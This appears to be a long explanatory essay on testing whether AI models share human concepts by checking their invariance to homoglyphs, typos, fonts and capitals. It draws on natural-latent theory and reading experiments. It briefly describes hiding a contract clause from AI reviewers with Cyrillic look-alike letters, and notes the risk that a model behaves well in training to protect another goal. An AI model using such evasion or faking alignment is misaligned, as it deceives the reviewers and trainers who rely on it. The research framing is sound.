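# Using changes that people ignore to test whether AI models share human concepts

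## What the test is and what it assumes

People recognise a written word even when its form changes. They read "liability" as the same word in Times or Arial, in capitals or small letters, and usually even when it is misspelt as "liabilty". Researchers can make the same changes to the text they give an AI model and check whether its response stays the same. If the model's responses are unaffected by changes that people ignore, but still affected by changes that people react to, that may be evidence that it has the same concepts as they do.

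In *The new DDoS*, the software developer paultendo imagines a contract in which someone has replaced the Latin "a" in "liability" with the Cyrillic letter "а". The two letters match pixel for pixel in more than 40 fonts, so a lawyer reading the contract sees nothing odd. But the file is different, and a search for "liability" will miss the altered word. The developer tested whether an AI contract reviewer would miss the clause too. With three such letters swapped, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, both older models by now, still reported every clause.

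### What a reader sees and what a model receives

The Unicode standard gives every character a unique number, called its code point. The Latin "a" is U+0061, and the Cyrillic "а" is U+0430. *Data interference* (Di Cristofaro, 2025) describes how text gets from a file to the screen. The file holds bits, an encoding maps the bits to a code point, the code point identifies an abstract character, and the font supplies a glyph, the shape that appears. Homoglyphs are characters with different code points whose glyphs look the same, or nearly the same. Readers see only the glyphs, while software works from the code points, so people and software can count different numbers of items in the same text. Di Cristofaro gives a short message with emojis and look-alike letters that a person would count as eight items, but three standard text-analysis tools counted nine or thirteen.

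Before a language model receives text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are fragments from a fixed list, and replaces each token with its number. The model therefore doesn't receive the shapes of the letters, and usually doesn't receive single letters either. Developers commonly build the list by merging sequences of bytes that often occur together in a large sample of text. *Beyond Two Bytes per Letter* (2026) explains why this method handles Cyrillic poorly. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, a Cyrillic letter takes two bytes where an unaccented Latin letter takes one, and Cyrillic sequences are rarer in mostly English samples, so the tokenizer learns fewer and shorter merges for them. A lone Cyrillic letter inside an English word is rarer still, so the altered "liability" breaks into unfamiliar pieces, whose numbers don't show that the two letters look alike. The model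 must have learned the connection from other text, or infer the word from its neighbours.

A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text and answers in text, can receive the contract as a picture. In *See the Text*, Xing, Yan and colleagues (2025) built a system that converts all its text input to images. It cuts each image into squares of 14 by 14 pixels and merges every four neighbouring squares into one unit of input for the language model. If the two letters look identical in the font, the system gets the same input for both versions of "liability". It cannot respond to them differently, so passing the test doesn't show that it shares human concepts.

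So a change can only test a model whose input it reaches:

| Change to "liability" | Input of a text model | Input of a vision-language model reading an image |
|---|---|---|
| Cyrillic "а" for Latin "a" | changes | stays the same in many fonts |
| Invisible character added | changes | usually stays the same |
| Different font | stays the same | changes |
| All capitals | changes | changes |
| "liabilty" | changes | changes |
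| "l1ability" | changes | changes |

The row for fonts has an exception. Some decorative lettering on social media uses separate Unicode characters, such as the double-struck capital A (U+1D538), and these do change what a text model receives.

### Ignoring the right things

A perturbation is a controlled change to an input, such as swapping a letter or changing the font. It is human-invariant if people still take the input to mean the same thing, whether or not they notice the change. A model or a person is invariant when different inputs produce the same response or nearly the same representation, which is the pattern of activity that an input produces in a model or a brain.

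Invariance alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "yes" to every question is invariant to all typos. The test therefore also requires sensitivity, which means responding differently to inputs that differ in a way that matters. The Unicode Consortium's *Glossary of Unicode Terms* makes the same distinction for units of writing. In English, "b" and "d" are distinct units because "big" and "dig" are different words, whereas an upright and an italic "a" are one unit because no two words differ only in whether an "a" is italic.

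Whether an edit is human-invariant depends on the word as well as the type of edit. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) lists input changes for which software testers can predict the effect on a model's output without knowing the right answer. According to this list, deleting, swapping or shuffling characters should leave the output unchanged. That is a sensible default for finding bugs, but *Perturbations in the Wild* points out that an automatic edit can turn "dumb" into "dub", which is another word, and a model that reacts to it has made no mistake. A test of concepts therefore needs people to check the altered items, or at least a sample of them.

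### Three kinds of ignored change

Human-invariant perturbations fall into three groups, and people ignore them for quite different reasons.

*Unnoticed changes* include homoglyphs and invisible characters, such as the zero-width joiner (U+200D), which holds some emojis together and has no shape of its own. Readers see little or no difference in the text. They miss these changes because of fonts and eyesight, and would miss them just as completely in a word they had never seen before. When a text model makes an error after such a change, the most likely explanation is that it received worse input than the reader did.

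*Stylistic changes* are visible to readers but don't change the meaning, such as a different font, capital letters, or British "colour" for American "color". Readers have the information but ignore it, which is much closer to what we want from a test of concepts. The information can still be useful, though. Capitals can signal shouting, a spelling can reveal where the writer went to school, and case occasionally changes the word, as with "polish" and "Polish".

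*Repaired errors* are typos and substitutions such as digits for letters. The reader sees that something is wrong and works out what the writer meant. *Pixel-KWS* (2026), which describes a system for finding a typed keyword in recorded speech, shows how these errors differ from homoglyphs by altering the phrase "the bridge is closed" in both ways. One version contains thirteen homoglyphs that are almost indistinguishable from the original letters, while the other contains nine digits that are easy to see. Repair depends on knowing the language and having enough context, so people differ in how much they can repair. A model that repairs the same errors as people must share some of their knowledge about which words exist and which are likely in a given place.

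Even that may not amount to sharing a concept. Rawal and Toneva, in *Perturbed examples reveal invariances shared by language models*, treat invariance to typos and invariance to synonyms as separate capabilities when they compare language models. A spell-checker can correct "liabilty" to "liability" without representing that the word concerns who pays. All three groups consist of changes to a word's appearance or spelling, so they most directly test whether the model identifies the same word. Showing that it also shares the concept requires a further argument.

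### The test in one sentence

To test whether a model shares human concepts, researchers change an input in ways that leave its meaning the same for people and check whether the model's response stays the same. They also check whether the response changes when edits of similar size alter the meaning.

"Liability" happens to supply a good comparison. Swapping in the Cyrillic "а" changes one character and leaves the reader's word intact. Swapping the first letter for a "v" also changes one character and gives "viability". Call the original *x*, the human-invariant version *x′* and the different word *y*, and let *d* be the distance between two of the model's responses, or between two of its representations. If the model shares the reader's concept, then

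*d*(*x*, *x′*) < *d*(*x*, *y*),

and *d*(*x*, *x′*) should be small.

If the opposite order appeared reliably across many words, it would be evidence against shared concepts. The strength of that evidence depends on the kind of change. A text model may fail on homoglyphs only because those fragments never appeared in its training data. Failure on capitals or British spelling is stronger evidence, because both are common in ordinary training text.

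The prediction can hold even if *d*(*x*, *x′*) is not zero. A Cyrillic letter in an English contract suggests a copying error or a trick, and a good reader who could see it would take note. A model may detect the odd letter and still interpret "liability" correctly. Measurements of its internal state will then show a difference unrelated to the concept, so the researcher has to specify in advance which response, or which part of the representation, should stay the same.

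Researchers more often look for shared concepts by comparing how models and people relate concepts to one another. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025), for instance, uses a language model's representations to predict how similar people judge two concepts to be, which of three objects they pick as the odd one out, and how they sort things into categories. The perturbation test addresses the prior question of which inputs count as the same thing at all, and it uses cases on which nearly all readers agree instead of a scale of ratings.

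The test also relies on people's behaviour as a proxy for how they represent inputs, which nobody can measure fully. *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021) defines a shared invariance using two functions, one that gives the network's representation of an input and one, *g*<sub>human</sub>, that gives a person's. If the network represents a set of inputs identically, the invariance is shared when *g*<sub>human</sub>(*x<sub>i</sub>*) ≈ *g*<sub>human</sub>(*x<sub>j</sub>*) for every pair in the set. Researchers have no access to *g*<sub>human</sub>, so in practice they must rely on what people report or do. Under this definition, they start with differences the network ignores and check whether people ignore them too. The test described here mostly does the reverse, starting with changes that people ignore.

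### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Why would anyone expect a machine to ignore the same things as a person? One answer is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed. An abstraction in this sense is a summary that drops most of the detail of a system and keeps what helps to predict other things. A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but to predict the rest of the gearbox one needs a single number, the gear's angle of rotation. An explainer on the web forum LessWrong, *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, splits the hypothesis into three sub-claims:

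- **Abstractability.** The physical world allows such summaries: the information about a system that matters far away from it has many fewer dimensions than the system itself.
- **Human-compatibility.** These summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.
- **Convergence.** A wide variety of minds and learning systems can be expected to arrive at them.

Written words seem to fit the pattern. A reader can learn almost nothing about page nine of a contract from the exact curve of an "a" on page two, but a good deal from the fact that the word is "liability". This can be made precise with the concept of a natural latent, a variable that explains all dependence between parts of the data and can be inferred from any one part. Training a model to predict text would then favor keeping the word and dropping the curve. The perturbation test gives evidence about human-compatibility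 and convergence jointly, and very little about abstractability.

The hypothesis is about the physical world, but spelling is a human convention. In the vast amounts of human writing used to train a model, "colour" and "color" appear in the same contexts many thousands of times. If the model treats them alike, it may have learned to do so from people's habits, and a model trained on different data might not. The explainer includes a similar caveat, that convergence on human abstractions will probably depend heavily on how far an AI system's data and knowledge match ours.

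John Maxwell, a commenter on Wentworth's work, distinguishes two versions of the hypothesis. The *unique* abstraction hypothesis holds that there is one definitive set of abstractions for people and machines alike, while the *useful* abstraction hypothesis holds that there is a limited stock, from which different minds may use different ones. A model that divides up its inputs in an unfamiliar way would be evidence against the unique version but might be consistent with the useful one.

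### Why alignment researchers care

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and people express their intentions in human concepts. If a model has the concept its trainers have in mind, training is more likely to attach its goal to that concept than to a proxy that matches the concept in the training cases but not in later ones. Shared concepts would also help researchers who study the internals of models recognise what they find there.

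The most hopeful scenario is called "alignment by default". In it, one model learns a simple representation of human values from unlabelled data, and a second model, trained on human examples, uses that representation. According to the explainer, Wentworth gives this a 10–20% chance of working, even if the first model does contain such a representation. The explainer's own objection is that a system able to represent human values can also represent what people *say* about values, which may fit the training signal better. Shared concepts could also increase the risk that a model behaves well in training to protect some other goal, since to do this it must understand well what its trainers want. Passing the perturbation test would ease the worry that a model misunderstands us, but it would give us very little evidence about what the model is trying to do.

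### Where the idea comes from

The test draws on three bodies of work. Robustness research alters inputs to find out where systems fail, and it provides most of the altered text and most of the results on models. The science of reading studies how people get from marks on a page to words, and it shows which changes readers ignore and at what stage of reading. Theories of convergent representation, such as the natural abstraction hypothesis, concern whether separately trained systems end up with similar internal patterns. In a recent example of this third kind of work, *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) compares models within five "linguistic equivalence classes". Each class has 150 groups, and each group contains an anchor sentence and 50 others that share one property with it, such as meaning or syntactic form. None of the classes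 varies only the look or spelling of the words.

No published paper appears to propose the whole test described here. The closest is Karne's *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026), which studies Serbian. Serbian has two scripts in everyday use, Latin and Cyrillic, with an almost perfect letter-for-letter mapping between them, but the tokenizer in the study produces no tokens in common for the two. Karne used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a model's internal activity as a small set of active features, to check whether the same sentence activates the same features in both scripts. The overlap was well above that for unrelated sentences, and Karne offers Serbian as a general way to evaluate how abstract a model's representations are. However, the study covers only one stylistic change, which any Serbian reader would notice. It compares the effect of that change with the effects of paraphrases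 and unrelated sentences, but not with those of small edits that alter the meaning. It also tests only whether the features are abstract, and abstract features need not match human concepts.

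## The formal case for inferring shared concepts from shared invariances

The inequality *d*(*x*, *x′*) < *d*(*x*, *y*) compares one altered word with one different word. A claim that a model and a person share concepts implies that they would sort many inputs the same way, including inputs nobody has tried. Elementary set theory is enough to score their agreement on a sample, but extending the result beyond the sample requires an argument. The most developed candidate is Wentworth's work on natural latents.

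### Concepts as partitions

A partition divides a collection into groups that don't overlap and leave nothing out. We can partition inputs by putting two in the same group whenever a mind responds to them alike. On this account, two minds share a concept to the extent that their responses produce the same groups.

The groups depend on the question. People put "form" and "FORM" together when naming the printed word, but not when counting capital letters. Below, the question is which word a string spells.

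Now take a set of strings and list every pair. Let *E*<sub>H</sub> be the pairs that people treat as equal and *D*<sub>H</sub> the pairs that they treat as different, and let *E*<sub>M</sub> and *D*<sub>M</sub> be the same for the model. Then

invariance rate = |*E*<sub>H</sub> ∩ *E*<sub>M</sub>| / |*E*<sub>H</sub>|

sensitivity rate = |*D*<sub>H</sub> ∩ *D*<sub>M</sub>| / |*D*<sub>H</sub>|

The invariance rate is the share of human-equal pairs that the model treats as equal, and the sensitivity rate is the share of human-different pairs that it treats as different.

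Consider four strings: "form", "FORM", "fоrm" with a Cyrillic "о", and "from". They make six pairs. People treat the three pairs among the first three strings as equal, and the three pairs that include "from" as different. Five simple systems would score as follows:

| System | Groups it forms | Invariance | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splits off only the Cyrillic string | {form, FORM}, {fоrm}, {from} | 1/3 | 3/3 |
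| Merges everything | {form, FORM, fоrm, from} | 3/3 | 0/3 |
| Compares code points | {form}, {FORM}, {fоrm}, {from} | 0/3 | 3/3 |
| Counts letters, ignoring case and order | {form, FORM, from}, {fоrm} | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Sorts as a reader does | {form, FORM, fоrm}, {from} | 3/3 | 3/3 |

The perfect invariance rate of the system that merges everything proves nothing, as with the program that always answers "yes". Some real image networks also merge too much, responding alike to pictures that people find quite different. Both rates reach 1 only if the model partitions the sample exactly as people do, which for four strings means matching one partition out of 15 possible ones.

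Both rates also depend heavily on the sample. Splitting one string off from a group of *n* breaks 2/*n* of the group's pairs. With three variants of "form", the model's failure on the Cyrillic string lowers its invariance rate by two thirds, but with twenty variants the same failure lowers it by only a tenth. Reporting the rate separately for each kind of change is therefore safer. Sensitivity is also easy to inflate. If "banana" replaces "from", the letter counter scores 3/3, so the different words need to be near misses.

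Even a perfect score is limited evidence that a model shares human concepts. A short script that lowercases text and replaces look-alike letters with their Latin equivalents would also get a perfect score, without understanding what the text means. Many different rules also agree on any finite sample but diverge outside it. To infer a shared concept, we need some reason to expect that a model that agrees with people on the sample will also agree with them on other cases.

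### Natural latents

One possible reason is that the data themselves favour a particular summary. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a result of this kind in *Natural Latents*. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who each learn a probabilistic model of the same environment. The agents make identical predictions about two observable parts of it, *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>, but may explain them with different latent variables (unobserved quantities that a model uses to account for its data). Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses.

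The answer involves two conditions on a latent Λ:

- **Mediation.** Once Λ is known, the parts are independent: *P*(*X*<sub>1</sub>, *X*<sub>2</sub> | Λ) = *P*(*X*<sub>1</sub> | Λ) · *P*(*X*<sub>2</sub> | Λ). Everything the parts have in common goes through Λ.
- **Redundancy.** Each part is enough to work out Λ by itself: *H*(Λ | *X<sub>i</sub>*) ≤ ε for every *i*. Here *H* is the conditional entropy, the average number of bits of uncertainty about Λ that remain after seeing *X<sub>i</sub>*, and ε is a small error.

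A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk of the gas reveals it, and given the temperature, the detailed states of two distant chunks are independent.

A small example shows how the theorems work. Someone tosses a coin to choose between "form" and "from" and writes the chosen word twice, tossing again before each copy to decide between capitals and small letters. Let *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> be the two copies. The identity of the word is a natural latent because either copy reveals it and, once we know it, neither copy gives more information about the other. Whether the first copy is in capitals is not a natural latent, because seeing the second copy leaves a full bit of uncertainty about it.

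Wentworth and Lorell's first theorem is that any latent satisfying mediation determines any latent satisfying redundancy, because information present in both parts must have passed through whatever connects them. Suppose Alice keeps track only of the word, while Bob keeps track of the word and the case of the first copy. Bob's latent also satisfies mediation, so it must determine Alice's, and Bob can get hers by dropping the case. Alice can't recover Bob's latent from hers, since she didn't keep track of the case.

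Their second theorem, guaranteed translatability, adds the converse. If both agents use latents that satisfy mediation, Alice can be certain that hers is a function of Bob's if and only if hers is natural. The "only if" part follows because Bob could use *X*<sub>1</sub> itself as his latent, which trivially mediates between *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>. Alice's latent must then be a function of *X*<sub>1</sub> and, by the same reasoning, of *X*<sub>2</sub>, which is the redundancy condition.

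Both theorems tolerate some error. In a worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in each. The bias satisfies mediation exactly. The majority result is only approximately redundant, because the two batches may disagree if the coin is nearly fair. The remaining uncertainty averages 0.058 bits, so the theorem guarantees that the bias determines the majority result to within about 0.12 bits.

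*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* leaves open, in a footnote, whether low entropy implies that some fixed rule recovers the value with high probability. A standard inequality in information theory shows that it does, and it also connects ε to the error rates that experimenters measure. If ε bits of uncertainty are left, the best guess is wrong at most ε/2 of the time, or about 3% in Carol's case.

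Real representations also carry detail unrelated to the latent, which strict redundancy rules out. A looser definition allows the latent to include random noise, provided that once either part is known, the other adds no information about the latent. Lorell (2026), in *redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, used AI systems to prove that if such a noisy latent exists for two observables, a noise-free one also exists, with a total error at most 1,771 times as large. The proof checker Lean verified the argument, and contributors have since lowered the constant to 96. But a noisy latent with a total error of 0.01 bits still guarantees a noise-free one only to within 0.96 bits, almost the full bit needed to distinguish "form" from "from". Lorell's numerical experiments suggest that the true constant is about 2, which would make the result far more useful.

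The theorems guarantee that a translation from Bob's latent to Alice's exists, but they don't limit how complicated it can be, a weakness that more precise constants won't fix. If Bob memorises *X*<sub>1</sub> word for word, he satisfies the conditions, but few people would say that he has Alice's concept. Wentworth and Lorell offer a plausible informal argument, though not a proof, that minds really do converge. A natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, so systems with limited capacity should tend to use it. It is also the largest variable that satisfies redundancy, so systems that must cope with unreliable individual inputs should tend to track it.

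### What redundancy predicts about altered text

The point about unreliable inputs leads directly to perturbations. Suppose Λ is a natural latent over parts *X*<sub>1</sub>, …, *X<sub>n</sub>*, and someone alters *X*<sub>1</sub> while leaving the rest alone. Each remaining part still determines Λ to within ε, and extra evidence can't increase average uncertainty, so

*H*(Λ | *X*<sub>2</sub>, …, *X<sub>n</sub>*) ≤ *H*(Λ | *X*<sub>2</sub>) ≤ ε.

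A mind that combines evidence from all the parts can therefore keep its original answer. The more parts remain unaltered, the less the change should affect the answer, but if every part changes from "form" to "from", the answer should change too. With only two parts in conflict, the theory doesn't determine which one to trust.

The prediction depends on the assumption that the mind combines the parts, because redundancy only ensures that the information is available. A system that reads the word from the first copy and ignores the second would satisfy every condition above and still fail when someone alters the first copy.

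The parts could be repeated mentions of a word in a document, which fits the definition well. They could also be the letters of a single word, but these aren't strictly redundant, since nobody can identify "liability" from one "b". They come closer to meeting a weaker condition, that all the parts but one determine the latent. If a smudge covers any one of the last eight letters of "liability", the rest still identify the word, but if it covers the first, the word could be "viability". Short words are much more often ambiguous when one letter is hidden. "Form" could be "worm", "farm", "foam" or "fork", depending on which letter is hidden, and the reader needs the rest of the sentence to identify it.

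This gives a more detailed test than an average rate. Researchers can work out which single-letter changes leave a word recoverable, then check whether the same changes cause errors in both people and models. If people and models rely on the same redundancy, they should fail on the same items.

The choice of parts also determines what counts as style. In the coin-toss example, the letter case of each copy was chosen independently, but a real contract usually uses one font throughout. If the parts are its pages, the shape of an "a" on page two helps predict how page nine looks, though it reveals little about what page nine means. The font is therefore redundant across the pages, and a latent that omits it fails mediation. To get a latent that contains the text but not the font, we have to take as our parts two copies of the contract in independently chosen fonts. So the theory gives a reason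 to ignore the font only if the relevant data vary in font, as they do across everything a person reads in a lifetime but usually not within a single document.

### Where the premises fail

Translation is guaranteed only if Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to the same observables. A reader and a text model don't have the same observables, because "form" and "fоrm" (with a Cyrillic "о") look identical to the reader but are different inputs to the model.

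Wentworth and Lorell allow the agents to disagree about other observables, so one could limit the comparison to something both can infer, such as the sequence of ordinary letters. But the model has to learn which code points look alike before it can infer that sequence, and the theorem doesn't cover that step. A vision-language model reading an image of the page comes closer to meeting the premise, which is one reason input format matters to the results.

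Two agents will also never agree exactly. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* explains that when the agents' distributions match only approximately, mixing in a very small amount of a second distribution can undermine the guarantee. Altered text is a small addition of this kind, because nearly everything people and models read is unaltered. *a robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* offers a partial fix. A latent that is natural over a mixture and stays natural when the proportions change is also approximately natural over each component. This suggests varying the share of altered text in a perturbation test instead of testing a single mix. A latent that is natural only when almost all the text is unaltered may not be natural over the altered text.

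Conditional entropy is also an average over the inputs an agent expects to see, so rare inputs barely affect it. If altered strings make up one in a million inputs, and each leaves the agent with one bit of uncertainty about the word, they add only 0.000001 bits to *H*(Λ | *X<sub>i</sub>*). Two agents could therefore satisfy the theorem almost perfectly and still disagree about every altered string.

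The theorems therefore don't imply that a model with natural latents will pass the perturbation test. A model could fail on Cyrillic homoglyphs, which are rare in English text, without contradicting anything Wentworth and Lorell prove. A model that passes on rare strings shows that its way of sorting words extends beyond familiar data the same way ours does, which the theorems don't guarantee. The general hypothesis also allows exceptions, since Wentworth's *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* states it only for most human concepts.

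### Differences that people cannot see

People treat "form" and "fоrm", which has a Cyrillic "о", as equal because the same light reaches their eyes. Defining concepts by people's responses seems to treat this limit of eyesight as part of the concept. If so, a model that distinguishes the two strings has better information than people do, and lowering its score for that would be a mistake.

The simplest remedy is to ask people whether they can tell two strings apart, and to count only the pairs they can tell apart but still read as the same word. In the example, this removes the pair "form" and "fоrm" but keeps "form" with "FORM" and "FORM" with "fоrm". The system that splits off the Cyrillic string now scores 1/2 instead of 1/3.

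But removing all homoglyph pairs would be excessive. A lawyer who learns that one letter in "liability" is Cyrillic will still read the clause as being about liability. Her judgment can't come from failing to notice the swap, so it supports counting the pair as equal. An experimenter can ask for this judgment by pointing out the change and then asking which word it is.

Some concepts, such as colour, are partly defined by the limits of our senses. The linguist Geoffrey Sampson (1983) notes in *Is Roman Type an Open-Ended System?* that there are infinitely many colours, but that human vision and the properties of light fix the boundaries of the whole range. Two fabrics that differ only in how they reflect infrared are the same colour in the ordinary sense. A camera can detect the difference, but that doesn't make our concept of red mistaken, and a model that called the fabrics different colours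 would be using the word wrongly. The eyesight objection is therefore strong for written words, whose identity doesn't depend on how sharp our vision is, but weak for colours.

### Hofstadter on the letter A

The rates are meaningful only if there is a human partition to compare with and a sample can represent it. In *Metafont, Metamathematics, and Metaphysics*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (1982) gave a reason to doubt that anyone could write that partition down. He was answering the computer scientist Donald Knuth, whose program Metafont draws letters from numerical parameters such as the length of a serif. Knuth had printed a psalm in which 28 parameters shifted from one character to the next, so that an old-fashioned typeface gradually became a modern one. Hofstadter argued that no finite set of such parameters could produce every possible A and nothing else.

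He separated two demands. Completeness means that the program can produce every A, and consistency means that it produces nothing else. Either is easy to meet alone. For example, a program that prints every possible pattern of dots will eventually print every A, along with everything that isn't an A. *Why Meta-Font Struck a Nerve* (Zender, 2026), an editorial for a reprint of the article, connects the two demands with true and false positives in today's AI systems. Completeness and consistency also correspond closely to the invariance and sensitivity rates, and the dot-printing program resembles the system that merges everything.

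Hofstadter's evidence was a page of 56 capital A's from a lettering catalogue. Some have no crossbar and others have several. The A of the typeface Stop doesn't even seem to be open at the bottom or closed at the top. Designers also keep producing new variations. The typeface Shatter looks like a broken-up Helvetica Medium Italic, and nobody setting parameters for Helvetica beforehand would have included one for shattering. Hofstadter compared the category with the truths of arithmetic, which no consistent formal system can capture in full, but he called this comparison a metaphor and not a proof.

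If he is right, no list of fonts and distortions covers everything that people read as an A, so a model could pass on the whole list and fail on a typeface that someone designs next year. Testing is still useful, because we only have to judge examples, not generate them all. If a model correctly reads 300 typefaces chosen at random from a large catalogue, we can be 95% confident that it fails on no more than about 1% of that catalogue, though we learn much less about typefaces unlike any in it.

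His argument also applies to people. He wrote that "no finite entity (inanimate mechanism or animate organism)" could produce all the A's and only A's. Human readers don't have the complete category in their heads either, so a model doesn't need it to share their concept.

Sampson raised a narrower objection, that the 56 letters all came from display faces, which designers make for visual effect. He suggested that the faces used for printing books might form a closed category that finitely many parameters could cover. He also argued that some of the 56 aren't A's at all, and that people could read one odd shape from the typeface Cathedral only because the letters around it are normal. In a reply in the same issue, Hofstadter pointed out that Helvetica, which Sampson had treated as a book face, appears mostly in display work. He also argued that sober typefaces vary just as inventively in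 finer details, such as the ends of strokes.

These two expert readers couldn't agree on whether a shape was an A, so the boundaries of the human partition are blurred, and a test should exclude items on which readers split from both rates. Sampson's point about context is a reason to show each altered letter both alone and inside a word. Otherwise, a model may get credit for recognising a letter that it only guessed from the letters around it.

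Hofstadter thought that letters consist of roles, such as "crossbar" and "post", and that each letter has close rivals. If the post of a "T" extends even slightly above the crossbar, the letter becomes a "t". Pairs like this make good sensitivity items because a tiny change in shape moves the input into another group, while a complete change of typeface does not.

### When no two inputs give the same state

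The argument so far assumes that a model sometimes treats two inputs alike. This is clearly true of its final answers but almost never true of its internal states. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that decoder-only transformers, the usual design for models that generate text, almost surely give every input its own representation at the last token. The model uses this representation to predict what comes next.

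In the proof, the researchers treat the squared distance between the states for two different inputs as a function of the model's parameters. Because the model's components are smooth in a strong sense (real-analytic), this function is either zero for all parameters or zero only on a set so thin that a random choice of parameters has probability zero of landing in it. The researchers then give one choice of parameters that separates the two inputs, which rules out the first case. Finally, they show that no finite number of ordinary training steps moves the parameters into the thin set. Exceptions have to be deliberate, such as giving two tokens exactly the same initial vector.

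Computers round numbers, so the theorem alone doesn't establish what happens in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of inputs in each of several models and found no two identical states, even after coarsely rounding the model's weights. They also recovered the exact input from the states at a single layer, with no errors on 100 inputs of 20 tokens each. However, the result applies to sequences of tokens rather than raw text. If a tokenizer lowercases text before splitting it, "form" and "FORM" become identical before reaching the model. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) adds that the property doesn't extend to arbitrary vectors fed in place of real tokens. An artificial input that reproduces a model's output need not resemble the original input at all.

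If "alike" means having identical internal states, every such model scores 0/3 for invariance and 3/3 for sensitivity, just like the program that compares code points. But a state that preserves the prompt can also contain an abstraction of it, so Nikolaou and colleagues go too far in concluding that hidden states are "not abstractions but the prompt in disguise". The same is presumably true of people, whose brains don't enter identical states on seeing "form" and "FORM". The test therefore needs a looser standard of sameness.

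One option is a tolerance, so that two inputs count as equal if their representations are less than some distance τ apart. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the three human-equal pairs in the example lie at these distances:

- "form" and "FORM": 2
- "form" and "fоrm": 5
- "FORM" and "fоrm": 6

With τ = 5.5, "form" counts as equal to both of the others, but those two don't count as equal to each other, so the groups are no longer a partition. If the human-different pairs lie at 4, 7 and 8, no value of τ classifies every pair as people do. A better score, which doesn't require choosing τ, compares every human-equal pair with every human-different pair and counts how often the equal pair is closer. Here that happens in 7 of 9 comparisons.

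A fixed tolerance is also stricter in some layers than in others, because distances differ in scale. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between any two of the sampled inputs was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.620 in the last. Distances therefore need rescaling within each layer, for instance by dividing them by the typical distance between unrelated words.

The alternative is a readout, a rule that turns the internal state into an answer, such as the word the model names or the output of a small classifier trained on its states. Inputs with the same answer again form proper groups. But since the state preserves the whole input, some readout exists for *any* partition of the inputs, including the human one. A readout that sorts inputs as a person does may therefore show only that the researcher trained a capable classifier. Guaranteed translatability has the same weakness, because the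 function that is guaranteed to exist may be arbitrarily complicated.

The readout therefore has to be simple, and researchers should fit it only on unaltered text. If a classifier trained to tell "form" from "from" in ordinary print also classifies "FORM" and "fоrm" (with a Cyrillic "о") correctly without further training, the model must already represent them in a way that groups them with "form".

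## Laboratory experiments on what readers ignore

Both the invariance rate and the sensitivity rate depend on knowing which strings people treat as equal. Finding this out requires experiments even for "form" and "FORM", because someone who reads both correctly may still take slightly longer over one of them, and nobody can notice a delay of a hundredth of a second in their own reading. Psychologists have measured delays of this size for decades. Their results suggest that readers ignore some changes almost completely and others only in part, and that the same change can cause no delay in one task and a considerable delay in another.

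### Masked priming

Most of the evidence comes from masked priming, a method that Forster and Davis introduced in 1984. It measures whether a string shown too briefly to be noticed speeds up the response to the next word. Marcet, Ros-García and colleagues (2026), in *Are letter identity and letter order encoding functionally separable*, used it with Spanish readers. Each trial went as follows:

1. A row of hash marks appeared on the screen for 500 milliseconds (ms).
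2. The prime, such as NEVTRAL, replaced the hash marks for 50 ms.
3. The target, such as "neutral", replaced the prime and stayed until the person responded or two seconds had passed.
4. The person pressed one key if the target was a Spanish word and another if it wasn't.

The hash marks and the target hide the prime, so people are mostly unaware of it, but they still respond faster when the prime resembles the target. To find out whether readers ignore a change, the researcher compares average response times after three primes: the altered word, the unaltered word, and a control with an unrelated letter in the same place as the change. If the altered prime speeds up responses as much as the unaltered word does, the change made no measurable difference in the first moments of reading.

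The prime is hidden, so people can't deliberately work out what "NEVTRAL" was meant to say. They also have no surrounding sentence to help them, and they always respond to a correctly spelled target. Each person sees each target once, and across the group every target follows each type of prime equally often, so a few hard words can't distort the comparison.

In the first experiment, 30 people responded to 240 words. They took 593 ms on average after the identical prime (NEUTRAL), 601 ms after the visually similar one (NEVTRAL) and 608 ms after the dissimilar one (NEZTRAL). A look-alike letter slowed responses about half as much as an unrelated one. A statistical model that allowed for differences between people and words estimated each of the two increases at 8 or 9 ms, with 95% intervals from about 3 to 15 ms. The experiment used only two pairs of similar letters, I/J and U/V, so other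 pairs may give a different proportion.

These delays are tiny, little more than 1% of the response time, and accuracy didn't reliably differ between the conditions. Readers ignored the "V" if we measure only accuracy, but they ignored about half of it if we measure response time.

### Look-alike digits and letters

People can read digits as letters even more easily. *R34D1NG W0RD5 W1TH NUMB3R5* (Perea, Duñabeitia and Carreiras, 2008) tested primes such as M4T3R14L on Spanish students who had never learned this style of spelling. In the first experiment, with 28 students, average response times were 651 ms after MATERIAL, 655 ms after M4T3R14L and 668 ms after MOTURUOL, which has unrelated letters in place of the digits. None of the students reported noticing the primes. The second experiment, with 24 students, added controls made of unrelated digits and symbols.

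Kinoshita, Robidoux and colleagues (2013), in *Visual similarity effects on masked priming*, then compared look-alike digits with look-alike letters in the same English words. They replaced every A, I, S and B in a seven-letter word, which meant at least three characters. ABANDON became 484NDON with similar digits and HRHNDON with similar letters. The table gives the average response times, in milliseconds, for 37 students in this experiment and for the second Spanish one:

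| Prime | Perea and colleagues | Kinoshita and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Identical word | 558 | 504 |
| Similar digits | 563 | 509 |
| Similar symbols | 556 | not tested |
| Similar letters | not tested | 519 |
| Unrelated digits | 599 | 530 |
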